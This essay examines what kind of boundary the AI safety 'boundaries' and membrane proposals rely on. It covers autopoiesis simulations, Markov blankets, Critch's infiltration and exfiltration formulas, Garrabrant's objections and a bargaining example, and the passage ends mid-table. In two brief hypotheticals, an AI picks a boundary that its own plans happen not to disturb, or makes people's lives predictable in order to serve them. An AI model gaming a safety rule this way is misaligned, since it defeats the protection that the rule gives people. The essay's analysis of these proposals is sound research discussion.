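# What kind of boundary do the «boundaries» and membrane proposals for AI safety rely on?

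## Three things the word "boundary" can mean

Since 2022 several AI safety researchers have proposed that an AI system should respect the boundaries, or membranes, of people and other living systems. A cell, a person, a household and a country each have an inside and an outside, and the researchers think an AI system would do far less harm if it entered the inside only with permission. Andrew Critch, who opened the discussion with a series of essays, writes «boundary» in double angle marks to distinguish his technical term from a personal limit or an arbitrary rule. Chris Lakin prefers the term "membrane". David "davidad" Dalrymple has included boundary rules in a plan for building AI with mathematical safety guarantees.

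The vocabulary of these proposals comes from biology, the mathematics from probability theory, and many of the examples (fences, firewalls, national borders) from law and custom. These may not all involve the same kind of boundary. An argument that holds for a cell membrane may fail for a national border, so it matters which kind a proposal relies on.

Three kinds of boundary apply to a yeast cell in a flask of sugar water on a lorry driving from Germany into Switzerland. The first is the cell's membrane, a film of fats and proteins a few millionths of a millimetre thick, which the cell makes and repairs from what it eats. The second is part of a biologist's model of the cell. It is a small set of variables, such as how many sugar channels are open, through which the medium has all its effects on the interior. The third is the national border. Once the lorry crosses it, Swiss law applies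 to the flask instead of German law, although the crossing changes no molecule inside.

The membrane would exist even if nobody had ever drawn a map or written an equation. The variables are part of the model, and people disagree about how far they also describe something in the yeast. The border exists because two governments, and the people who deal with them, act as though it does.

### A boundary that the system makes

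The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production, in the early 1970s to name the kind of organisation that they thought sets living things apart from other machines. In their definition, which *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (2026) quotes in full, an autopoietic machine is a network of processes that produce components. The components must keep regenerating the network through their interactions and make it a concrete unit in space. An allopoietic machine, such as a car factory, produces something other than itself.

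Von Kamp (2002) points out in *Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry* that the definition of autopoiesis does not contain the word "boundary". The word appears in a six-point key for recognising autopoietic systems, which Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974) gave in *Autopoiesis*. The key requires that the unit have an identifiable boundary, that the boundary's parts hold it together by their own interactions, and that the unit's own processes produce those parts.

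The 1974 paper also contained a computer simulation, which its authors meant as a minimal case that would satisfy these conditions. The simulated world is a grid, filled mostly with particles of raw material, the substrate (S). Among them sits one catalyst (K). A third kind of particle, the link (L), is absent at the start. Three rules then do everything:

1. When the catalyst meets two substrate particles, they fuse into a link and the catalyst stays as it was: K + 2S → K + L.
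2. Links that meet can bond. Each link can hold at most two bonds, so links form chains, and a chain can close into a ring: Lⁿ + L → Lⁿ⁺¹.
3. Any link can fall apart at any moment into the material it came from: L → 2S.

In *Simulated Autopoiesis in Liquid Automata*, Battle (2024) ran a program based closely on the original and recorded the timing of one run. The first link appeared at step 1 and the first bonds by step 3. By step 8 the links had nearly surrounded the catalyst, but one link could not bond to its neighbour because the program permits only obtuse angles between bonds. The ring closed at step 16, after that link had decayed and the others had formed new bonds.

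Keeping the ring closed is harder than closing it once, because every link eventually decays. Von Kamp describes how the repair works in a version that the engineer Barry McMullin wrote in 1997. Substrate can pass through the ring, because a link can absorb a substrate particle on one side and release it on the other, but loose links and the catalyst cannot. The catalyst therefore keeps making links from the substrate that enters, and these links build up inside. When a link in the ring decays, one of the loose links nearby has a good chance of drifting into the hole and bonding with both ends.

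The published account of this lacked a rule for more than twenty years. When McMullin tried to rebuild the program from the 1974 description, he found significant discrepancies between the algorithm described and the published results. Varela let him examine the unpublished FORTRAN code, which contained the missing rule. McMullin and Varela (1997), in *Rediscovering Computational Autopoiesis*, call it chain-based bond inhibition and judge it critical to the whole effect. The rule prevents two links from bonding while either is next to a link that already has both its bonds. Without it, the loose links inside the ring tend to bond to one another, and since bonded links do not move, they never reach the hole.

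This detail shows what it takes for a boundary to be part of the process it encloses. The ring exists because the catalyst makes links, and it keeps spare links inside, where they can repair it when it breaks. Battle's own version, in which particles drift through continuous space instead of hopping on a grid, sometimes produces small closed rings with no catalyst inside, which he calls zombies. They look like boundaries and enclose some space, but they cannot repair themselves and decay back into substrate. When there is a catalyst, Battle finds that the system behaves like a simple regulator. As bonds accumulate, less substrate reaches the catalyst and it makes fewer links. As links decay, the flow of substrate recovers and production rises again.

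Von Kamp doubts that the 1974 ring passes its own authors' test. Nothing in the simulated world produces the catalyst, and the key covers such permanent ingredients only by an exception that he finds questionable. He also worries about the moments when the ring is broken. The two ends of an open chain do not interact, so by the strict reading there is no boundary until a link happens to fill the hole, even though a human observer sees a membrane with a temporary gap. Nobody can predict whether a link will fill it. Von Kamp admits that this standard is very conservative, and he built an extended version of the simulation that he thinks meets it. The standard would be an awkward basis for a rule about what to protect, because an animal with an open wound would lose its boundary when it most needed others to respect it.

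Maturana and Varela left reproduction out of the definition and held that autopoiesis in physical space is necessary and sufficient for life. The simulated ring is therefore an illustration and not a living thing, whether or not von Kamp's objections hold.

Battle also considers a much thinner sort of boundary in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Some patterns, such as the glider, keep re-forming as the rules run. The surrounding cells that must be in the right state for a glider to survive can be called its boundary. But Battle observes that these cells don't hold anything in or keep anything out. They are conditions that an observer has worked out, so this boundary is close to the kind that comes from probability theory.

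### A boundary made of variables

Two variables are conditionally independent, given a third, if neither carries any information about the other once the third is known. A simplified model of the yeast cell has three variables. The medium is rich or poor in sugar, the cell's sugar channel is open or shut, and the interior is well stocked with sugar or not. The medium affects the channel and the channel affects the interior, so the variables form the chain medium → channel → interior.

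Suppose there are 1,000 such cells, half of them in rich medium. The channel is open in 90% of the cells in rich medium and 10% of those in poor medium. A cell with an open channel is well stocked 80% of the time, and a cell with a shut channel 20% of the time.

| Medium | Channel | Cells | Well stocked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | Open | 450 | 360 | 80% |
| Poor | Open | 50 | 40 | 80% |
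| Rich | Shut | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Poor | Shut | 450 | 90 | 20% |

Somebody who knows only the medium can already predict a good deal about the interior. In rich medium 370 cells out of 500 are well stocked, or 74%; in poor medium it is 130 out of 500, or 26%. If she then learns that a cell's channel is open, her estimate becomes 80% in either medium, and the medium has nothing to add. In symbols,

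p(medium, interior | channel) = p(medium | channel) × p(interior | channel).

This holds for the 500 cells with open channels. Of these, 90% are in rich medium, 80% are well stocked, and 360 are both. That is 72%, exactly the product of the two shares (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72).

Here the channel is a Markov blanket for the interior, a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside and the outside statistically independent. It can easily stop being one, for example if some sugar also seeps through the fatty part of the membrane, so that 30 of the 50 cells with shut channels in rich medium are well stocked instead of 10. The share of well-stocked cells among those with shut channels is then 60% in rich medium and still 20% in poor. Even when we know a cell's channel is shut, knowing its medium again helps predict whether the cell is well stocked, although the membrane is intact. The modeller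 can restore the blanket by adding a variable for the seepage.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in the 1980s for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it directly. A variable's Markov blanket is the smallest set of other variables that, once known, makes it independent of all the rest. The set consists of the variable's parents (those with arrows into it), its children (those it has arrows to) and its children's other parents. A «boundary» as Critch defines it is similar to a Markov blanket, but approximate and directed.

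The knee-jerk reflex, an example Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues use in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, shows why the co-parents are included. Motor neurons in the spine can fire because a doctor tapped the knee with a hammer or because the patient's brain sent a command to kick. Ordinarily the tap carries no information about the command. But once an observer knows that the neurons have fired, learning that there was a tap makes a command less likely, since the tap already explains the firing. To screen off the command from everything else, the observer therefore has to know about the tap as well. So the tap belongs to the Markov blanket of the motor command, even though it comes from outside the patient's body.

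### Whether a blanket is in the world or only in the model

Where the hammer is doesn't matter if you are only using a Markov blanket to simplify a calculation, but it matters a great deal if you want the blanket to mark the edge of the patient. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that researchers throughout a whole literature have moved from one use to the other without noticing. They call the first kind a Pearl blanket, which is a feature of a statistical model, and the second a Friston blanket, which is supposed to be a real boundary between an organism and its surroundings.

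The second name refers to the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his free energy principle, a mathematical framework in which self-organising systems act to keep down a quantity that is roughly how surprising their sensory input is. Friston's best-known demonstration, from 2013, is a simulated "primordial soup" of particles in a viscous fluid, which push and pull on one another at short range. A third of them cannot exert electrochemical forces on the others. Once the soup seems to have settled, Friston records which particles affect which electrochemically in a grid of ones and zeros, and treats the grid as a network. He takes the eight most densely connected nodes as the internal states. He then finds their parents, children and co-parents, divides these into sensory and active states, and colours the particles accordingly. The picture shows a core with a layer around it, very like a cell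 with a membrane.

Bruineberg and colleagues are not impressed by the likeness, because when forces are short-range and particles are closely packed, the neighbours of any tight cluster will surround it. The procedure also rests on choices that come from outside the mathematics. Friston counts the electrochemical forces and ignores the Newtonian ones, though both act in the soup, and he fixes the size of the core beforehand. The simulation produces a blanket in a network model of the soup, and Bruineberg and colleagues say that ascribing the blanket to the soup itself treats an abstraction as a concrete thing.

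They argue more generally that a blanket is always the blanket of something, so somebody has to pick the inside first. Choosing a different node in the same network gives a different blanket, and one can draw a blanket around a whole cell or around half of it. The blanket also depends on how detailed the model is. A coarse network has an arrow straight from the hammer to the spinal neurons, while a finer one puts a tendon, a muscle and a sensory nerve in between, and each refinement changes which variables lie next to the inside. Modellers usually choose the simplest network that accounts for the data, so their choice varies with the data available.

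Bruineberg and colleagues quote a 2018 paper by Maxwell Ramstead, Paul Badcock and Friston that gives the surface of a cell, the sensory tissues of an animal and a well-chosen set of web nodes around a province as examples of Markov blankets. They reply that if a blanket can be placed anywhere, it no longer shows where a system ends. Anyone who wants to draw conclusions about real boundaries then faces a dilemma. They can keep Pearl's construct, which is sound but doesn't settle where organisms end, or they can add premises about what an organism is, in which case the conclusion rests on those premises rather than on the mathematics.

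The paper was published with 35 commentaries. One commentator disagreed with the paper, arguing that we should not expect a general theory of agents to yield a single boundary, and that a theory is not arbitrary or a mere instrument just because it needs auxiliary assumptions to find its boundaries.

The reply seems right about science. A biologist studying infection and one studying the nucleus will put the edge in different places, and both edges can be real. But it is less useful for writing a rule for a machine. A machine can't follow the rule "Leave this person's boundary alone" until somebody has decided which variables count as inside, at what grain, and based on what data. If the machine makes those decisions itself, it may choose a blanket that its plans happen not to disturb. Living things make this harder because they move and exchange their matter, and whether a fixed set of variables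 can follow them is an open problem.

### A boundary that people agree on

A conventional interface is a dividing line with rules for crossing it, and it holds because people or programs recognise or enforce it. Examples include the German–Swiss border, a property line, a password prompt and the rule against opening a colleague's post.

Unlike a membrane, these boundaries are maintained by agreement. In the twentieth century, engineers straightened stretches of the river Meuse along the border between Belgium and the Netherlands. The border stayed where the old river had run, which left patches of each country on the other country's side of the river. At the start of 2018, a treaty moved the border to the new channel. Surveyors examining the riverbank in 2017 could have found the border only from marker posts that people had put there to record an agreement.

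Recognition and enforcement usually go together, but either can keep a line in place alone for a while. Hikers keep off an unguarded field because they think it belongs to someone. A firewall drops a forbidden packet whether or not the sender knows the rule. Security engineers use the word "membrane" for a wrapper around every reference that passes between two sets of programs, and it too lasts only as long as some program enforces it. A line with neither recognition nor enforcement is at most a historical fact, like the frontiers of the Hanseatic cities.

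Conventions also let us distinguish a crossing from a violation. A crossing is any passage through or around a boundary, and a violation is a crossing that the system's own decisions, or a rule, did not permit. A lorry with the right papers and a lorry full of contraband can cross a border in the same way, but only the second crossing is a violation. The formula for conditional independence has no term for this difference. Information that a person asked for and information that a swindler planted can both reach her through her eyes and ears, and both leave the blanket intact. The state of the membrane doesn't settle the question either, since a surgeon working with the patient's consent cuts through skin that the patient's own body made without violating the boundary.

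### Three questions for each proposal

The things that the AI safety proposals are meant to protect often have all three boundaries in roughly the same place. A person grows and heals her own skin, a modeller can treat her senses and muscles as a Markov blanket, and the boundary set by the law of assault is also close to her skin. When the boundaries coincide, we can't tell which one a rule relies on unless we imagine one of them gone and check whether the rule still works. A proposal may need more than one kind of boundary.

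1. Would it still work if others made and repaired the boundary? After a severe burn a patient may live behind skin that a laboratory grew and a surgeon attached. A rule against cutting people protects her as well as it protects anyone, so that rule has no need of self-production. A rule that picks out the beings to protect by looking for systems that build their own edges does need it, and might pass over whatever depends on outside help for its upkeep.
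2. Would it still work if the information-flow condition failed? Real interiors leak, as the cells with seeping membranes did. A proposal that measures harm by what gets past the blanket has to specify how much leakage it can tolerate, and who chooses the variables. A proposal that needs only a fence in a known place loses nothing when the fence fails to make the two sides independent.
3. Would it still work if nobody recognised the line? The yeast's membrane goes on sorting molecules in a flask that everyone has forgotten. An access permission that no person or program honours gives an AI system nothing to respect, and a proposal that depends on such permissions also needs an account of who grants them and who enforces them.

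## Critch's definition: an approximate, directed Markov blanket

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, gave his «boundaries» a mathematical definition. In short, he defines a living system's boundary as an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is a blanket because it statistically separates an inside from an outside, as the sugar channel did for the yeast. It is directed because influence enters through one part and leaves through another, and approximate because real boundaries leak. Later work also treats blankets as a matter of degree. Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, gives every point in space a blanket strength between 0 and 1, and Zarncke (2025), in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, accepts blankets that let a small amount of information past.

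The definition has four clauses. For Critch, a living system is

- (a) a part of the world that has
- (b) a boundary, which approximately separates the system's interior, its viscera, from everything else in the causal sense, where
- (c) the boundary has active features, which direct influence outward, and passive features, which direct it inward, and
- (d) boundary and viscera together carry out a decision-making process that perpetuates all four of these properties.

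Clause (d) is deliberately circular, because the properties that the process maintains include having such a process. Critch wants the definition to fit both individual people and humanity as a whole, so that AI systems could respect humanity's efforts to continue existing and perhaps help with them. He also wants parties with very different values to be able to agree on where a boundary lies, and he thinks that is easier if boundaries are defined by information and causation rather than by anyone's preferences.

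### The four parts of the world

Clause (a) treats the world as a Markov chain, a sequence of states in which each state depends only on the one before. If you knew exactly how the world is now, knowing how it was yesterday would not help you predict tomorrow. Each state contains every detail of the world at one moment, and Critch splits it into four parts without leaving anything out or counting anything twice. The parts need not be separate regions of space.

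| Part | What it covers | In a yeast cell | Its next state may depend directly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment (E) | Everything outside | The medium and the rest of the world | E, P, A |
| Passive boundary (P) | Features that the environment mainly controls ("perceptions") | Sugar sensors on the surface | E, P, A |
| Active boundary (A) | Features that the viscera mainly control ("actions") | Pumps that push acid out | V, A, P |
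| Viscera (V) | The interior | The chemistry inside | V, A, P |

The last column leaves out four direct influences: from the environment to the viscera, from the environment to the actions, from the viscera to the perceptions, and from the viscera to the environment. Clause (b) requires these four to be weak.

Lakin (2023), in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, explains this in plain language. Light acts on a person's eyes, which send signals to the brain, but it doesn't act on the brain directly. Lakin simplifies the picture by merging P and A into a single boundary, which loses the distinction between the environment acting on a person's senses and acting on his actions. If somebody seizes a man's hand and signs a cheque with it, the environment has acted directly on his actions. Critch's version counts that as a leak, but the merged version allows it, just as it allows light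 to reach an eye.

### Measuring the leaks

Mutual information is the number of bits by which learning one variable reduces our uncertainty about another, on average. Conditional mutual information, which we can write as I(X ; Y | Z), is the same quantity for someone who already knows Z. Critch uses it to define two kinds of leak:

Infiltration = Agg I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Exfiltration = Agg I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

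The subscript t is the present step and t+1 the next one. Infiltration is the information that the present environment gives about the system's next interior and actions, beyond what its present interior, actions and perceptions already give. Exfiltration runs in the other direction. It is the information that the present interior gives about the next perceptions and environment, beyond what the present actions, perceptions and environment already give. "Agg" stands for some way of combining the values for all the steps. In *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022), the mathematician Scott Garrabrant connects the two directions with familiar values, writing that keeping information in maintains privacy and keeping outside features from controlling the inside maintains free will.

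A toy world shows how the first formula works. The environment is a fair coin tossed at every step. The passive boundary shows the result of the previous toss, so it carries no information about the present one. The viscera are either heads or tails. They normally copy the passive boundary, but with probability q there is a leak and they copy the present toss instead. The active boundary never changes.

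Suppose an observer knows everything except the present coin and wants to predict the next state of the viscera. The viscera will match the passive boundary unless a leak occurs (probability q) and the coin differs from the boundary (probability ½), so the chance of a mismatch is q/2. The observer's uncertainty is therefore H(q/2) bits, where H is the binary entropy, H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x).

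Suppose she can now see the coin. Half the time it agrees with the passive boundary, and she is certain what the viscera will do. The other half of the time it disagrees, and there is a mismatch with probability q, so her uncertainty is H(q). Her average uncertainty is therefore ½H(q). Infiltration is the reduction in her uncertainty from seeing the coin, H(q/2) − ½H(q).

| Chance of a leak (q) | Uncertainty before seeing the coin | Uncertainty after | Infiltration (bits) |
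|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.052 |
| 0.5 | 0.811 | 0.500 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Exfiltration is zero throughout, because neither the coin nor the passive boundary depends on the viscera. If we reverse the example, so that the coin is inside and the environment copies the active boundary except when there is a leak, exfiltration takes the values in the last column.

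The calculation does not depend on what the two viscera states mean. A leak that cures someone and one that kills them produce the same 0.052 bits if they happen equally often. Infiltration therefore measures how far the environment bypassed the boundary. Treating it as a measure of harm requires the further premise that bypassing somebody's boundary is bad in itself or usually leads to something bad.

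The choice of "Agg" also matters. Critch suggests an average, possibly one that discounts some steps, or the maximum, but doesn't choose between them. Suppose a system lasts for 1,000 steps, and its boundary is perfect except at step 500, when the viscera copy the coin for certain. The average infiltration is only 0.001 bits, which can be lower than for a boundary that leaks slightly at every step, but the maximum is 1 bit. A single breach can be enough to kill someone, so a rule for protecting people should probably use the maximum or something close to it.

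Critch's condition also differs from the blanket in the yeast example, which compared the inside with the outside at a single moment. Suppose a woman looks at a coin in a glass case on Monday and sees heads. On Tuesday she lies in bed with her eyes shut and remembers it. Her senses and muscles now carry no trace of the coin, but her memory matches it, so her boundary does not make her inside independent of the outside. Infiltration is still zero, because Critch's formula treats her present interior as known, and someone who knows what she remembers now learns nothing from the coin about what she will remember a moment later. This seems right, because remembering the coin doesn't require anything to cross her boundary on Tuesday.

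Perception does not count as a leak either, because in Critch's formula anything that arrives through the passive boundary adds nothing to infiltration. Zarncke writes that real boundaries need to leak, since otherwise an agent could not learn from its environment, but this applies only to a wall that lets nothing through. It therefore matters what the passive boundary contains and how quickly things pass through it.

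### How long is a step?

Critch says future work could add a parameter for the resolution of the time steps, but he doesn't think it's crucial. It looks more important than he suggests when we apply the formula to a person.

Suppose each step lasts a second, and a camera is about to flash at a woman when one step begins. There is no sign of the flash in her eyes yet, but by the end of the step it has reached her eyes and then her brain. Someone who knew about the camera could therefore have predicted her next interior better than someone who knew only her present interior, actions and perceptions. Under the formula, this counts as infiltration, and so does most ordinary perception when steps are this long.

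Very short steps cause the opposite problem. Suppose each step lasts a picosecond, a millionth of a millionth of a second, in which light travels about 0.3 millimetres. Suppose also that the passive boundary is a shell half a millimetre thick at the surface of her body, and the active boundary is another half-millimetre just beneath it. Since nothing travels faster than light, no influence can cross either layer within one step, so infiltration and exfiltration are both exactly zero. They stay at zero even if someone shoots her, because the bullet spends many steps inside the passive boundary on its way in and counts in the formula as something she perceives. Two such layers would also give a perfect boundary to any bucketful of water in the middle of the sea. Relatedly, Zarncke says that the only true physical blanket is the light cone, the limit of what light could have reached.

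Critch could reply that he meant the passive boundary to be a person's senses rather than the skin. With short steps and a passive boundary that contains only the senses, the formula gives the verdicts we want, because the flash comes in through the eyes and the bullet doesn't come in through any sense. But then somebody has chosen the step and the contents of the passive boundary to get those verdicts. Two parties who agree on how to split up the world, and on a probability distribution over its histories, can also agree on how much information leaks. Critch's hope that boundaries have a meaning that different parties can verify therefore also requires them to agree on the split.

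Nobody could calculate these quantities for a real person, because the four parts together describe everything in the world. Critch left compressed versions of the variables, which an organism could represent mentally, for a possible later post.

### Decisions that keep the system going

To formalise clause (d), Critch defines a decision rule as any rule that takes the present viscera, actions and perceptions and gives probabilities for the next viscera and actions:

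r: V × A × P → Δ(V × A),

where Δ means "probability distributions over". A situation rule does the same job for the outside. It takes the present actions, perceptions and environment, and gives probabilities for the next perceptions and environment.

"Decision" has a broad meaning here. The rule could describe a system that updates its beliefs from what it perceives and then picks a nearly optimal action, though Critch finds satisficing (settling for an option that is good enough) more realistic. The rule could also be a neural network. For his purposes, only the type of the inputs and outputs matters.

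A decision rule doesn't take the environment as an input, so no rule can describe the system perfectly if the environment affects it directly. Critch measures how far a rule is from perfect with a description error, which must be zero when the rule is exactly right. One of his two examples is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra surprise (in bits) of someone who predicts with the rule instead of the true probabilities. In the coin world with q = 0.1, the best rule assigns a 95% probability to the viscera copying the passive boundary. Its error is 0.074 bits when the coin matches the boundary and 0.030 bits when it doesn't, for an average of 0.052 bits.

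This is the same number as the infiltration because, on this measure, the infiltration at any step is the smallest average error that any decision rule can achieve. Critch states part of this connection, namely that infiltration must be zero if a rule describes the system perfectly at every step.

He then says a rule fits well over a stretch of time if its total description error over that stretch is small. A good fit implies that the boundary stays fairly intact. Critch says it also implies that the system "makes sufficiently self-preserving choices", because its present state and actions don't stop the rule from applying later. Similarly, a situation rule that fits well implies a hospitable enough environment. Both rules must keep working for the organism to survive.

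Whether this is a test for self-perpetuation depends on what the term requires. In his prose, Critch requires that the system "takes actions that continue its own survival", but not that it build itself. A pebble doesn't meet this requirement, because it lasts a long time without doing anything. A robot vacuum cleaner does, because it lasts partly by avoiding the stairs and returning to its charger, although a factory made every part of it. A yeast cell also acts to keep itself going, and it makes its own parts, including its membrane. Critch's examples of boundaries include the fence around a yard, which a household can pay somebody else to mend.

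Critch's mathematical conditions seem to require less. He does not discuss pebbles, but we can apply his conditions to one. The rule "stay as you are" predicts an undisturbed pebble's next interior and surface almost perfectly. Hardly anything infiltrates the pebble, and nothing it does makes the rule less accurate. The rule therefore fits well, possibly for a million years.

Like the pebble, any system with zero infiltration has some rule that fits it perfectly, because we can write down whatever physics does to the viscera and the active boundary and call that the decision rule. The rule can even cover the system's death, as "When the sugar runs out, fall apart" correctly describes a yeast cell before, during and after its collapse. So the good-fit condition adds very little to clause (b) until somebody restricts which rules count as decisions, and Critch leaves that open.

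*Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets*, an essay from the MATS research programme, concedes that a rock's boundary is generally more robust than a living being's and lasts considerably longer. A reader disagreed, arguing that smashing a rock with a hammer destroys its blanket, while a person hit with a hammer will be injured but still exist, because people act on the world in ways that keep their internal states within a certain range. This exchange suggests adding a test in which we stop the system from acting and see whether it still lasts. A yeast cell would soon be in trouble if its pumps were jammed, but a pebble has no such activity to stop. The test requires an intervention, setting a variable from outside to see what changes, so observing undisturbed pebbles is not enough.

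A rule that protected only systems that pass the stronger test might exclude a patient on a heart–lung machine, who does very little to keep herself alive. The weaker condition covers her, but it also covers the pebble. For an AI safety rule, the weaker condition may still be the better choice, since an AI system that protects pebbles unnecessarily is merely inconvenient.

Neither version requires self-production. Nave (2022), in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, argues that living systems differ from machines in continually destroying and regenerating their boundaries and other components, so a stable Markov blanket is not a feature of organisms. Clause (d) requires a system to preserve four properties, not any particular molecules, so it can allow for this turnover. But it doesn't require turnover, and the vacuum cleaner would satisfy it. That suits Critch, who wants to include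 households and countries. It also makes his use of "living system" much broader than Maturana and Varela's.

### Why Critch rejects free-energy minimisation

Critch's four-way split closely resembles the one Friston and his colleagues use, which has internal, active, sensory and external states. Critch reports that after his second draft he came across a 2022 book by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston with a nearly identical diagram. The book also applies the idea to communities, as he does. The similarity encouraged him, but he had found Friston's own writings "somewhat inscrutable" about what counts as a decision, an inference or an action, and had built his version from Pearl's account of causality instead.

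The real disagreement is about what the system does behind its blanket. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston assume that it minimises free energy. Critch considers this a crucial mistake and gives three reasons:

1. Many organisms are satisficers, and a theory on which they minimise a quantity describes them less well.
2. Organisms can strike collective bargains that save energy, which they can then spend on goals of their own. A theory that presumes they are minimising energy overlooks these opportunities.
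3. Organisms probably don't exist because they minimise surprise to their world models. They are more likely to exist because they tend to perpetuate their own functioning as decision-makers.

The second reason is the weakest as it stands. Friston's free energy is roughly a measure of surprise, not the energy an animal gets from food, so an organism that minimises free energy need not be saving food energy. Critch may mean that a system with one quantity to minimise has no room for arbitrary goals. A defender of Friston could answer that the quantity already includes the goals. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* explains that a person has a strong prior expectation of being well hydrated and drinks to make it come true. Almost any goal can be rewritten as an expectation like this.

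The same rewriting can be used against the third reason, because an organism that strongly expects to go on living minimises its surprise by staying alive. But Friston's explanation is about what goes on in the organism, which predicts its sensations and acts to bring them about, while Critch's is about selection. Systems whose decisions keep them going last longer, so there are more of them around, which he calls "survival of the survivalists". An organism need not represent or minimise anything for that to be true. This makes Critch's assumption much easier to satisfy, but it also helps explain why so many things satisfy the formal version of clause (d).

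Partly for moral reasons, Critch doubted that active inference, Friston's theory of how organisms act, was the right basis for a precept about respecting boundaries. An AI system that modelled people as minimisers of surprise might treat making their lives predictable as a way to serve them. A system that used Critch's view would at least try to let them keep making decisions.

### Garrabrant's objections

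Garrabrant had earlier developed Cartesian frames, a way of dividing the world into an agent and an environment, and Critch describes his own formalism as something like a version of them extended over time. In a long comment on Part 3a, Garrabrant called the post his favourite thing he had read on the forum LessWrong in the last year, according to *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*. He particularly liked the directed arrows, and said they had shown him how important a mistake it had been to treat inside and outside as interchangeable. But he said the division of the boundary into active and passive parts was wrong.

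His alternative was to let the two parts overlap. The active part would be the smallest part of the boundary that contains all the information flowing from the viscera, and the perceptive part would be the smallest that contains all the information flowing from the environment. Critch replied that his definition already allows for mixed cases, since it requires only that the viscera or the environment "primarily" control a feature. Given a list of fine-grained features, he would use the Shapley value to decide which side controls each one more. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the credit for a joint result by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which they could join.

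Skin temperature, for example, depends on both the blood underneath and the air outside. Suppose that knowing the state of the body removes 30% of our uncertainty about skin temperature, knowing the state of the air removes 50%, and knowing both removes 90%. Knowing the body's state then removes 30 points if we learn it first and 40 if we learn it second, an average of 35. Knowing the air's state removes 50 or 60, an average of 55. Skin temperature belongs to the passive boundary because the air's average is higher.

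Garrabrant admitted that he had been responding to an old draft, but he wasn't satisfied. He wrote that a definition can divide the boundary cleanly, but that both sides or neither may seem to control some parts of it, and it is not obvious that the resulting categories are natural. The formulas support his objection. The body's direct effect on skin temperature counts as exfiltration if skin temperature is in the passive boundary, and the air's direct effect on it counts as infiltration if it is in the active boundary. A feature that both sides influence directly will therefore add to one total or the other wherever we put it. And if the two shares were 44 and 46 instead of 35 and 55, a small change in the weather could turn a warm breeze from something a person perceives into something that infiltrates her. Critch's definition is only meant to be approximate, so it can tolerate some ambiguity.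 But two people who want to check whether a leak exceeds a limit would first have to agree on how to classify many borderline features.

Garrabrant also objected to treating the parts of a boundary as physical nodes. He wrote *Boundaries vs Frames* after reading a draft in which the active/passive split was not yet central. In it, he points out that genes, memes and algorithms do not come with a ready-made division of the world into objects. Critch agreed with the distinction. He wants «boundaries» to include social ones, which are often awkward to describe in terms of particles but, he claims, are very often Markov blankets in a more abstract space.

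Critch gives no worked example, but a national border shows why one would help. If a country's passive boundary consists of its customs posts, then rain and radio signals constantly infiltrate it. To get a blanket, we would need variables such as who has been admitted and which goods have been declared. People invent these variables, and officials keep them accurate. For a border, then, the informational boundary seems to depend on an existing conventional one.

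Garrabrant's last objection was to clock time. He dislikes models in which an agent persists along a single line of time that exists before the agent does, and says he has avoided them in nearly all his work since 2016. He thinks time and boundaries are both mostly about some things screening off others, so a theory of boundaries should not take time for granted. Critch comes closest to answering this in Part 3a, though his caveat there addresses concerns from physics more than Garrabrant's objection. He says he knowingly leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics, and doesn't think this makes the concept useless.

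Both formulas compare only one time step with the next, so they miss information that crossed the boundary earlier. If a spy copied a man's diary last month, neither formula detects anything today, although the environment still contains an excellent guide to what the man will do. Garrabrant suggests that we might count the history of an agent's development as part of its boundary. The boundary would then include the copying, which would explain the match between what the man thinks and what the spy knows. Garrabrant admits that this is not very workable as advice, and that saying something interesting about boundaries using simple notions of time is better than saying nothing.

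## Where Critch applies boundaries

Critch began his series with bargaining, before defining boundaries mathematically. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch (2022) argued that most formal descriptions of rational agents omit that living systems need and maintain boundaries. The researcher Jan Kulveit objected that Friston and the whole field of autopoiesis understood this well. Critch agreed but said he meant fields built on utility functions, such as economics and game theory.

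### A safe place to walk away to

Game theory often predicts very little, because results known as folk theorems show that a huge range of outcomes could be stable when players meet repeatedly or can make commitments. Bargaining theory is an attempt to single out one of them. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the two players' gains over their disagreement point, the pair of payoffs they get if they don't agree.

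The disagreement point also sets the zero of each player's utility scale, the level that counts as neither a gain nor a loss. The standard axioms don't determine this level, because they fix a player's utilities only up to a choice of scale and starting point, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Suppose a baker and a café owner can earn £100 a day by working together, or £20 each if they fail to agree. If the baker's share is b, the café owner's is c, and their respective fallbacks are d₁ and d₂, the Nash solution maximises (b − d₁)(c − d₂), where b + c = 100. The product is largest when both gain equally over their fallbacks, so b = (100 + d₁ − d₂)/2. With equal fallbacks, they get £50 each.

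The café owner says that if the talks fail, he will smash her oven. She would then lose £20 a day, and his fallback would drop by £10. If she believes him, her share drops to £35, and he gains £15 without touching the oven. But she may be able to have him arrested, which would turn his fallback into a loss of £30. In that case, the threat leaves him worse off than if he had never made it.

| If the talks fail | Baker's fallback | Café owner's fallback | Baker's share | Café owner's share |
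|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go home | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| He smashes the oven | −20 | 10 | 35 | 65 |
| He smashes it and the police arrest him | −20 | −30 | 55 | 45 |

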